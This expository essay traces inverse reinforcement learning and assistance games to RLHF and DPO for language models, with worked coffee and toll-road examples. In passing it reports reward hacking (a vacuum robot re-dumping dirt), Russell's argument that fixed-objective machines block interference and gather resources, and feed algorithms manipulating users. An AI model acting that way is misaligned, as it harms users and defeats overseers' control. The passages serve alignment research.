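# Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games in the age of language models

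## Two plans for teaching machines what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behavior. An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine acting together. The machine's sole purpose is to help the person, but at the start only the person knows what would count as help. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop both ideas, and by 2019 he had combined them into a general proposal for how to build AI.

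The companies that later built chat assistants mostly followed a different plan. They trained large neural networks to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to produce answers that people rate highly. The two plans share enough vocabulary that it is hard to say whether the companies' plan replaced Russell's or absorbed it.

### Coffee or tea

Suppose a person, Maya, comes into the kitchen one morning wanting coffee, and a household robot is there. Her *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and she tries to make the total large over time. A cup of coffee might be worth 10, a cup of tea 2, and a scalded hand a large negative number. On mornings when she wants tea, the values for coffee and tea are swapped. Her *policy* is the rule that determines what she does in each situation. For example, she fills the kettle if it is empty, and she looks in the cupboard under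 the sink if the coffee tin is empty.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and uses trial and error to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects a lot of reward. IRL does the reverse, inferring the reward function from Maya's visible actions. This is more useful than just copying her movements because the copy stops working when someone moves the kettle, while a robot with a good estimate of what she wants can find another way to get it.

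The robot cannot see Maya's reward function, but it can hold a *belief over goals*, a probability distribution over what she may want, updated as evidence arrives. Suppose Maya wants tea on half of all mornings and coffee on the other half, so the belief starts at 50:50. She takes down the coffee grinder. If she does that on nine coffee mornings in ten, and on one tea morning in ten because the grinder is in front of the teapot, the belief moves to 90% coffee. The nine-in-ten and one-in-ten figures are a *human model*, an assumed rule for how a person with a given goal acts. If the human model is wrong, the robot can become very confident about the wrong drink.

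### From a question in 1998 to three principles in 2019

Russell posed the inverse problem in a 1998 conference paper, "Learning agents for uncertain environments". Part of its appeal was practical. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour spares the programmer from writing the reward function by hand, which people do badly. The textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

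Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) turned the question into procedures that a computer could run. Ng and Russell described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They derived three algorithms, two for an observer who knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic observer who has only a finite number of recorded runs. They also recognised that the set is large, which has remained a difficulty for the field. For example, a reward function that assigns zero to every outcome makes any behaviour optimal, including Maya's. As a rule of thumb, they preferred reward functions that separate the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives.

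*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) identifies two problems with building a helpful machine by having it watch people, infer their reward function through IRL, and act on it. It also uses coffee as an example. The first problem is that a robot that adopts Maya's reward function as its own will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective reward *for Maya*. The second problem is more fundamental. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare beans are, and let it spoil a pot or two.

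"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the person and the machine as players in a game, called CIRL for short and later known as an "assistance game". They share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. Because both receive the same reward, the person benefits from teaching and the machine benefits from learning, even though neither activity is specified as a goal.

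Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) turned this into a programme for the whole of AI. He repeats its three principles in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In paraphrase:

1. A machine has a single objective, to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

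"Behaviour" is broad here. It covers commands, requests and permissions, and even a failure to act.

The principles are aimed at what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls that model a mistake, arguing that outside a laboratory or a board game, people are very unlikely to write down an objective completely and correctly. A capable machine will pursue the faulty version anyway. It will also have reason to gather resources and block interference, since both help with almost any objective, so more capability makes the error worse. Russell instead proposes building machines that hold a belief about the objective, rather than receiving a finished one, and keep treating human behaviour as evidence about it.

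Russell argues that uncertainty about goals matters in practice when a machine can still learn more about them. He grants that when no further evidence can arrive, the machine can average over the possible goals and pursue the average. In the kitchen example, before Maya touches the grinder, the odds are 50:50 and coffee and tea are each worth 6 on average, so a robot that must act at once can pick either. If it can wait a few seconds to see what she reaches for, it can serve the right drink and collect 10. A robot with the averaged numbers as its fixed objective has no reason to wait. This argument seems right within its limits, and later work relies on it more than on any other part of the case.

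Russell has less evidence from deployed systems. His main example is the software that selects posts on social media. He writes that if it is set to maximise clicks, it will learn to manipulate users into being more predictable, and he cites a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote. The argument about fixed objectives doesn't need this example, but without it the argument is about what very capable machines would do, and its strength depends on how badly people specify objectives in practice.

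### How companies make a language-model assistant

In *If We Succeed*, published in spring 2022, Russell predicted that over the following decade AI would move back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems built on logic and probability, though he admitted that many colleagues disagreed. Such systems have an obvious place for a belief over goals. So far the field has instead moved further towards end-to-end deep learning, and one of the papers that set this direction came out in March 2022.

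The starting point was *pretraining*, in which engineers train a very large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any document. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that continuing a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Asked how to descale a coffee machine, a purely pretrained model may continue with three more questions, as a forum page would.

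Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started with GPT-3, a pretrained language model. They hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Training a language model to score highly on a reward model fitted to human comparisons is called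 *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text supplied, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores on two tests of social bias did not significantly improve. The models are now obsolete, but the sequence of steps used to train them became the template for later models.

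Some of the terms from the kitchen example also apply here. The language model is a policy, the conversation so far is the situation, and the next stretch of text is the action. The reward model takes the place of the reward function. The three steps have no counterpart to the belief over goals. The reward model returns one number for a prompt and an answer, and the procedure keeps no estimate of what a particular user might want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their models to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

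Russell, Dragan and others at Berkeley have taken the point further. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to produce single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking clarifying questions or hedging. They are promoting a rival method, so their claim deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is easy to see. A contractor comparing two replies to "make me something hot" may well rank a finished recipe above a question about what the user likes.

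Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward. When a maths problem has a known answer or a program comes with tests, a checker can score the output automatically, and laboratories now run reinforcement learning on such tasks at large scale. They have extended it from single answers to long agent runs, in which a model takes many steps with tools before receiving a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short SFT phase that sets the response format and tool-use syntax, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics, competitive programming, software engineering, web search and professional work. Beam's developers also train a separate "alignment expert" and combine it with the resulting model by distillation, which means training one model on guidance from both. *Navalia* (2026) also uses SFT and then reinforcement learning. Its example runs come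 from a stronger teacher model, whereas OpenAI paid people to write examples in 2022.

OpenAI's own statements also show that reinforcement learning is a major stage of training in its own right. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. The report gives little evidence of how much of the reward in those runs comes from checkers and how much from people.

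In Russell's terms, this last stage looks like a return to a very pure form of the standard model. Someone writes the tests, and the training run maximises the rate at which the model passes them. Russell could accept that for a maths problem, since he treats the standard model as a special case that is fine where people can state the objective completely. It suits software less well, because a program can pass every test and still not be what the customer wanted.

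### "A poorly studied method"

A few years before helpful assistants became a very large business, a well-known researcher offered a definition of helpfulness backed by theorems, yet hardly anyone trained an assistant on it. Laidlaw and colleagues ask why assistance games remain "a poorly studied method for training AI assistants". They say researchers had solved only toy versions and had largely dismissed anything bigger as intractable.

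A count of recent papers gives the same impression. Arb Research's *shallow review of technical ai safety 2025* lists 5 outputs from a year of work on assistance games, compared with 44 on sparse coding, a technique for finding interpretable features inside a network, and 16 on aligning models by adjusting them after pretraining. The reviewers guess that more than 500 full-time staff do the wider work of steering models by optimising their output, which is what post-training teams at most laboratories do.

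The review's page for *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists five titles. Russell or Dragan co-wrote four of them, and both co-wrote the 2016 paper. One of the four is titled *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which suggests that even some researchers in this small group are trying to do without the inference step.

These numbers are rough. The reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter reported that titles under an unrelated heading did not match real papers. The gap between 5 and 44 is probably too large for such errors to explain, but its meaning is less clear. Work under a research heading can decline because people gave up on the idea or because they absorbed it and stopped using its name.

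### Three senses of uptake

People might mean three different things when they say that AI developers took up an idea, and separating them helps to tell those cases apart.

*Uptake in description* means that the idea's mathematics can describe what practitioners do, whether or not they had the idea in mind. The reward model in InstructGPT is an example. OpenAI's team collected human choices and fitted a function that gives higher numbers to the answers people chose, which can be described as inferring a reward function from behaviour. How exact that description is is debatable, but using it requires no change to any system.

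*Uptake in behaviour* means that systems act as the idea recommends. Suppose Maya types "order more coffee" and her assistant asks whether she wants beans or ground before it spends her money. A good player of an assistance game would ask this when the answer matters and the question takes her little effort to answer. Laidlaw and colleagues give GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, as an example of a system that lacks this uptake, because it cannot ask questions when the task is ambiguous.

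*Uptake in training* means that developers train systems on the idea's own objective. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero, a building assistant for the video game Minecraft, on a reward it shared with a simulated human player. Only the simulated player could see the plan of the house. For language models, they propose a training recipe.

Each sense needs different evidence: the equations for description, what systems do with real or simulated users for behaviour, and the quantity the training run maximised for training. These can lead to different answers. An assistant may ask Maya about the beans because contractors wrote example answers containing questions like that, even though its training objective includes no belief over goals. A machine trained on a real assistance game may never ask her anything if its model of the human is bad.

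## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Whether a reward model fitted to human ratings counts as inverse reinforcement learning depends on how the term is defined. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives Russell's 1998 definition. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

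Later work mostly states the problem for a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. IRL tries to find R from the rest of the MDP and either a policy or some recorded runs of it.

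IRL also needs a model of how a person's behaviour depends on their reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this model as a function from reward functions to policies, which IRL has to invert. Nearly all the trouble with IRL arises because many reward functions can lead to the same policy and because the assumed model of the person may be wrong.

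Imitation does not infer R. An engineer trains a program on pairs of situations and actions, as in supervised fine-tuning, and the program learns to produce the action that goes with each situation. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the crudest version, replaying an expert's trajectory, fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time. Copying Maya's movements would similarly fail once someone moves the kettle.

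Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for inferring R. Some engineers only want a better imitator, so R doesn't have to match the expert's real aims as long as it produces good behaviour. Others want to find out what those aims are. The classical methods made good progress on imitation, but a machine that is supposed to help someone needs a correct model of what she wants.

### Four ways to choose among reward functions

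*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the conditions under which a policy is optimal. Suppose R assigns a number to each state. Let V be the list of long-run values, one per state, that the expert collects by following her policy. Call her action in each state a₁, and let P(a) be the table of next-state probabilities under action a. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition. Her policy is optimal exactly when, in every state and for every other action a,

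P(a₁)V ≥ P(a)V.

This condition means that if she switched to another action for one step and then returned to her policy, she would never land in better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because V is then zero too, and so are both sides. Ng and Russell exclude this solution with a rule of thumb that does not come from the data.

Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering R and got a guarantee in return. They assume that R is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. Any policy then has an expected discounted total for each feature, and its value is the weighted sum of those totals. Two policies with the same totals have the same value *whatever the weights are*. So the machine only has to match the expert's totals:

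1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Some mixture of the listed policies then comes within the tolerance of the expert's performance. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

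Suppose a commuter takes a toll road on seven trips out of ten. A machine that does the same matches her average travel time and spending, so it does as well as she does by her own standards, even though nobody has found out whether she cares about time or money. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the step of their algorithm that guesses the reward function does not necessarily recover the true one.

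Ramachandran and Amir keep all the candidates and compute a belief over them. Their human model is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the person chooses better options with higher probability, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × exp(α × sum of Q(s, a, R) over the observed actions).

Here Q(s, a, R) is the total reward she can expect under R if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and α is the observer's confidence in her competence. One mistake no longer rules out a reward function. The all-zero reward function also no longer fits perfectly, because under this model someone who wants nothing acts at random, so consistent behaviour is evidence against it. Ng and Russell's method is a special case. It returns the single most probable R when the expert is optimal, her whole policy is known, and most rewards are likely to be near zero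 under the prior.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that a machine acting on this belief does best by maximising the *average* reward function. Russell concedes the same for a robot that can learn nothing more. In tests on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, their estimates of R were more accurate than those from Ng and Russell's method. The agents in these tests were programs, one of which looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Ramachandran and Amir could score the estimates because they had generated the reward functions themselves, whereas a human driver's true reward function is unknown.

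Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature matching. Many different probability distributions over routes can produce the same feature totals, and they chose the one with maximum entropy, which commits to nothing beyond the match. For an environment without chance, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where f(ζ) lists the feature totals along the path, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. To fit θ, a program raises the weight of any feature that the drivers collect more of than the model expects, and lowers it in the opposite case, until the totals agree.

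Applying the exponential to whole paths, rather than at each junction, changes the probability of each route. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn. Ziebart and colleagues' model, which uses whole paths, gives each route a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model, which applies the exponential at each junction, gives 50% to the route with a different first turn and 25% to each of the others.

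Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 79% of the distance on average, compared with 72% for a simple fastest-route model. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The gains are modest, and they measure only how well the model predicts routes, since the data don't record what the drivers wanted.

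### One choice at a toll road

Suppose a driver can take a fast toll road, A, or a slow free road, B. If she values time, A is worth 2 to her and B is worth 0. If she values money, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The observer considers the two goals equally likely and then sees her take A.

If she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, her probability of taking A is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88 when she values time and e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27 when she values money. Observing her take A therefore raises the probability that she values time from 0.50 to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77.

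If the observer thinks she chooses badly on purpose, the sign of the exponent reverses. The worse road becomes the more likely choice, and the same trip lowers the belief to 0.14.

| Assumed human model | Chance of A if she values time | Chance of A if she values money | Belief that she values time, after seeing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better road more often | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Takes the worse road more often | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
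| Ignores her goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If an observer thinks a person is equally likely to choose well or badly, he learns nothing about her goal from her choice, and his probability stays at exactly 0.50.

Observing more trips helps only to a limited extent. If she takes A ten times in a row, an observer using the first row becomes practically certain that she values time, while one using the second row becomes practically certain that she values money. Over hundreds of trips, how often she takes A could separate these two explanations, since the first predicts A on 88% of trips and the second on 73%. But a third possible goal is to be delayed, which makes A worth −2 and B worth 0. A driver with that goal who chooses badly on purpose also takes A on 88% of trips, so no number of trips can distinguish her from a competent driver who values time.

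### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call the human model a *planner*, p, which maps a reward function R to a policy. They assume the observer has all the information that watching could provide, which is complete knowledge of the environment and of what the person does in every state. A pair (p, R) is compatible with this evidence if p maps R to the observed policy. The evidence rules out no reward function, because every R is compatible when paired with a planner that outputs the observed policy regardless of its input.

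IRL already had milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, is harmless because the best behaviour stays the same. Other ambiguities go away if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments, but more environments may not help if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

An observer could try to reject contrived explanations, such as "she drives badly on purpose and wants to be late", by preferring simple ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. They measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Since applying p to R yields the policy, no compatible pair can have a program much shorter than the policy's own. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum. In the first, the driver wants nothing and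 happens to behave as she does. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. In the third, she dislikes exactly what she does and always picks what she dislikes most.

A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine, which a full account would also have to include. They support the claim that a sensible account is longer with examples and label it a conjecture.

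Their other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward function in the sensible pair leaves the policy unchanged and makes the program only a few symbols longer. So even if the sensible pair were the simplest, the negated pair would be about as simple. If a prior gives the two equal weight, the average reward function that Ramachandran and Amir's machine would maximise is zero everywhere.

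One can avoid this result by choosing a programming language that gives the sensible pair a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which seems fair, since anyone designing one would already have to know which pair is sensible.

### Better prediction does not help either

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion informally. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to turn this table into any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considers it wide open.

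Machine learning usually improves by making models more accurate. But Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of the commuter would take the toll road exactly when she does, including on mornings when she has misread the clock. To do better than she does, the machine has to decide which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate prediction does not identify them. He therefore says that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

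He grants that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave nearly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. The argument is therefore much weaker against a route planner than against the most ambitious part of Russell's proposal, machines that make large decisions better than people can.

### How wrong can the human model be?

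Every model of human behaviour is wrong in some respect, so it helps to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate answer this for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. They count an error as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter test, if both rank all policies in the same order.

A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error on either test. The Boltzmann-rational model does much better on the weaker test, where it still finds the right optimal policies if, in every state, the real person takes the best action most often and has some chance of taking every action, whatever the exact probabilities. On the stronger test, it tolerates only a wrong value of α. Maximum *causal* entropy, a relative of Ziebart and colleagues' model, also tolerates only a wrong value of its one parameter on that test. Skalse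 and Abate place it between the other two models overall.

For the Boltzmann result to apply, an observer doesn't need to know how noisy the commuter is, only that her most frequent choice is the best one. But this has to be true in every state, and a systematic bias makes people usually choose wrongly in some states.

All three models also fail if the observer assumes the wrong discount rate, which surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. One can see why by adding deposits to the driver's reward function. Whenever she enters a state, she receives γ times its deposit, and when she leaves one step later, she repays the full deposit. Discounting makes the two amounts equal in value, so her best route doesn't change and her behaviour cannot reveal whether the deposits exist. An IRL program may therefore return a reward function that includes them. If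 the machine then plans with a different γ, the payments no longer cancel, and the remainder can change the best route.

Skalse and Abate note that their tests require an exact match and that a nearly correct γ would presumably give similar results. The deposits give reason to doubt this, because a small mismatch multiplied by a very large deposit still produces a large error. Skalse and Abate went on to measure the size of such errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

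Skalse and Abate also show that when the consequences of actions change, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward function carries over, even if the human model is exactly right. If no bridge existed while the observer was watching, for example, the inferred reward function can assign any number to crossing one. This weakens a main reason for using IRL, since Abbeel and Ng, like Ramachandran and Amir, prefer learning R to copying actions partly because R should carry over to new environments. Watching people in varied circumstances, as Russell's 1998 definition requires, reduces the problem.

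### Replies

People can also say what they want. Suppose the observer is again undecided between the first two rows of the table, and the driver says she took A to save time. If her statements about her goals are true nine times in ten, the observer's probability that she values time rises from 0.50 to 0.90. The probability that she chooses roads well also rises, from 0.50 to 0.82, because the observer can now compare her driving with her stated goal.

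This reply does not refute the theorem by pointing out that an observer has more evidence than choices whose link to a person's goals is unknown, because speech is behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy can include everything she says, and Christiano's lookup table can include her answer to any question. An observer who thinks she is as likely to say the opposite of what she wants as to say what she wants is back at 0.50. The same is true of the preference comparisons used in RLHF. Speech helps because we assume that people mostly know their goals and report them honestly.

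That assumption is reasonable but limited. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and others in which participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A driver can probably be trusted to explain why she took the toll road, but it is harder to say which of her statements about what makes a good city should count.

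Another possibility is to drop the assumption that the observer sees only the policy, and look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. If she were a program, an observer might be able to tell which from her code. A program that wants money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call when that chance is high, while one that wants to flatter Bob would estimate it from his manner and call when it is low. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and neurons have no names to go by.

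The most persuasive reply is that some of the missing assumptions are cheap.

Suppose the observer is 95% sure that the driver takes the better road more often, and gives a 5% chance that she takes the worse one more often. Seeing her take A then raises the probability that she values time to 0.74, close to the 0.77 it would reach if the observer were certain. On this reply, an observer should not start out neutral about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and call such starting points *normative assumptions*. They point out that people must share some of them, since they routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree.

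In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues build more detailed assumptions into a working program, which models a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. The program can infer a goal even from a failed plan, because the model predicts that some plans will fail. Assumptions about R can also help. Skalse and Abate note that if only a single transition carries reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm.

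Modest assumptions are enough to rule out the idea that the driver wants to be late, but they don't supply the detailed account of human error that Christiano asks for. A machine needs more of that account the more its actions differ from what people would have done themselves.

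## Whether training on human preferences is inverse reinforcement learning

Like inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF needs a model of how people choose. When OpenAI's contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, the rankings showed only which answers they picked, so training a reward model required assuming a rule that linked those picks to how good the contractors thought the answers were. The usual rule is Boltzmann rationality with two options, which makes the reward-model stage of RLHF closely resemble the methods of Ramachandran and Amir or of Ziebart and colleagues.

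### A click as a choice

Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving answer y to prompt x. A rater sees two answers, y₁ and y₂. If she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, she picks each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(y₁ over y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

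where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that she picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The toll-road driver who values time faces a gap of 2.

Engineers then adjust the reward model to maximise

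sum of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the rater picked and y⁻ the one she rejected. This is a search for the reward function that makes the raters' choices most likely. Ramachandran and Amir score a candidate reward function in the same way before they bring in their prior.

The method has the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the differences between their rewards, so we cannot tell from the comparisons whether the model handles one question better than another. We also cannot separate α from the size of the rewards, because a careful rater with mild preferences and a careless rater with strong ones can make the same choices.

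Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a click on a screen and Maya taking down the coffee grinder are the same kind of evidence. By then researchers were inferring rewards from demonstrations, from comparisons, and from people pushing a robot away or turning it off. Jeon and colleagues interpret each of these as a choice that the person makes, often implicitly, based on a single reward function.

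To use the idea, an observer has to specify what the person could have done instead. If Maya compares two cups of coffee, her options are the two cups. If she demonstrates how to make coffee, her options are all the ways she might have made it. If she pushes the robot's arm off the hob, her options are pushing it and leaving it alone. The same r appears in the exponent each time, so the observer can combine a demonstration, a comparison and a push into one belief about r.

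For language models, the idea puts two stages of the training pipeline on the same footing. A contractor who writes an example answer has picked it out of all possible texts, with probability

P(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the formula Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, with answers in place of routes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that comparing two answers under this distribution gives back Bradley-Terry. So the example answers and the rankings could both be evidence about one reward function. OpenAI's team used them separately.

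A written example is hard to interpret as a choice because we don't know what the options were. A contractor with a few minutes per prompt chooses among the answers she can think of and type, so a short example may show what she wants or only what she had time for. With a comparison, both options are on the screen. Comparisons also have a practical advantage, according to Sun and van der Schaar (2025) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, because people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one.

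### Does it deserve the name?

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF is a form of IRL. Sun and van der Schaar count it as IRL because it infers people's preferences or objectives from their feedback, although a table in their survey lists "Inverse-RL" and "Preference-based RL" separately and puts RLHF under the latter. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues distinguish the two in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), on the grounds that IRL learns from demonstrations and the agent's own output while RLHF learns from paired preferences. They disagree mostly about which data count. Russell's 1998 definition requires measurements of behaviour, which include clicks that indicate a preference.

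A more serious difference is that Russell wanted to find the reward function that the observed agent is optimising. A driver who takes the toll road pays the toll and arrives early, so her choice is evidence of what she wants. A contractor doesn't have to use the answer she picks. She is judging, under guidelines, what would be good for someone else, and what she is optimising may be closer to finishing the batch and keeping the job. The reward model therefore estimates what raters judge to be good, which is reasonable to want to know but is only indirect evidence of anyone's goals.

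It also matters what the engineers want the reward function for. Sun and van der Schaar note that researchers traditionally chose Bradley-Terry on heuristic grounds. A plain classifier that treats every chosen answer as good and every rejected one as bad can do better when the labels are noisy, because picking the best of several answers only requires getting the order right. Engineers who only need the right order among plausible answers are using inference to get a better policy, and have little interest in whether r describes a person.

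### Hiding the reward inside the policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, engineers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the SFT model. Let π be the policy and π_ref the reference. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution:

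π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. Nobody can compute Z(x), which here sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Now put this expression for r into Bradley-Terry. The Z(x) term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the quantity to minimise for each comparison is

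−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

The remaining terms are all probabilities that the language model already computes. An engineer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, known as DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023). They report that it performed at least as well as existing RLHF algorithms, with almost no tuning. Sun and van der Schaar cite later comparisons in which carefully tuned reinforcement learning with a reward model outperformed DPO.

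If DPO is IRL, though, the label may apply too widely to be useful. The equation that recovers a reward from a policy works for any model and any reference. It assigns high reward to whatever a model produces more often than its reference does, however the model was trained. This resembles one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which a driver wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. We can learn something about people from a DPO policy only because engineers fitted it to people's choices.

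Researchers can test how good such a hidden reward is by extracting it from a trained model. Wulfmeier and colleagues did this with models they had trained to imitate example texts. They had no access to the true reward behind the examples, so they checked whether the extracted reward correlated with standard quality scores. For summaries, the rank correlation with a common overlap score was −0.05, or almost none, for a model trained with ordinary SFT and 0.64 for one trained with an IRL method. On maths problems, the correlation for the IRL method was only 0.17.

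Swamy and colleagues ran a similar check on DPO. They trained a DPO policy and an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same model. The reward implicit in the DPO policy was worse at predicting held-out human choices and at picking the best of many candidate answers. So a policy contains a reward function, but that function is worse than one fitted separately.

### What a separate reward model buys

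Swamy and colleagues observe that by early 2025, developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model before training the policy. This is puzzling, because a reward model cannot contain any information about preferences that wasn't in the comparisons. They prove that RLHF and DPO, which skips the reward model, arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the optimum each time. The extra step should therefore waste computing power.

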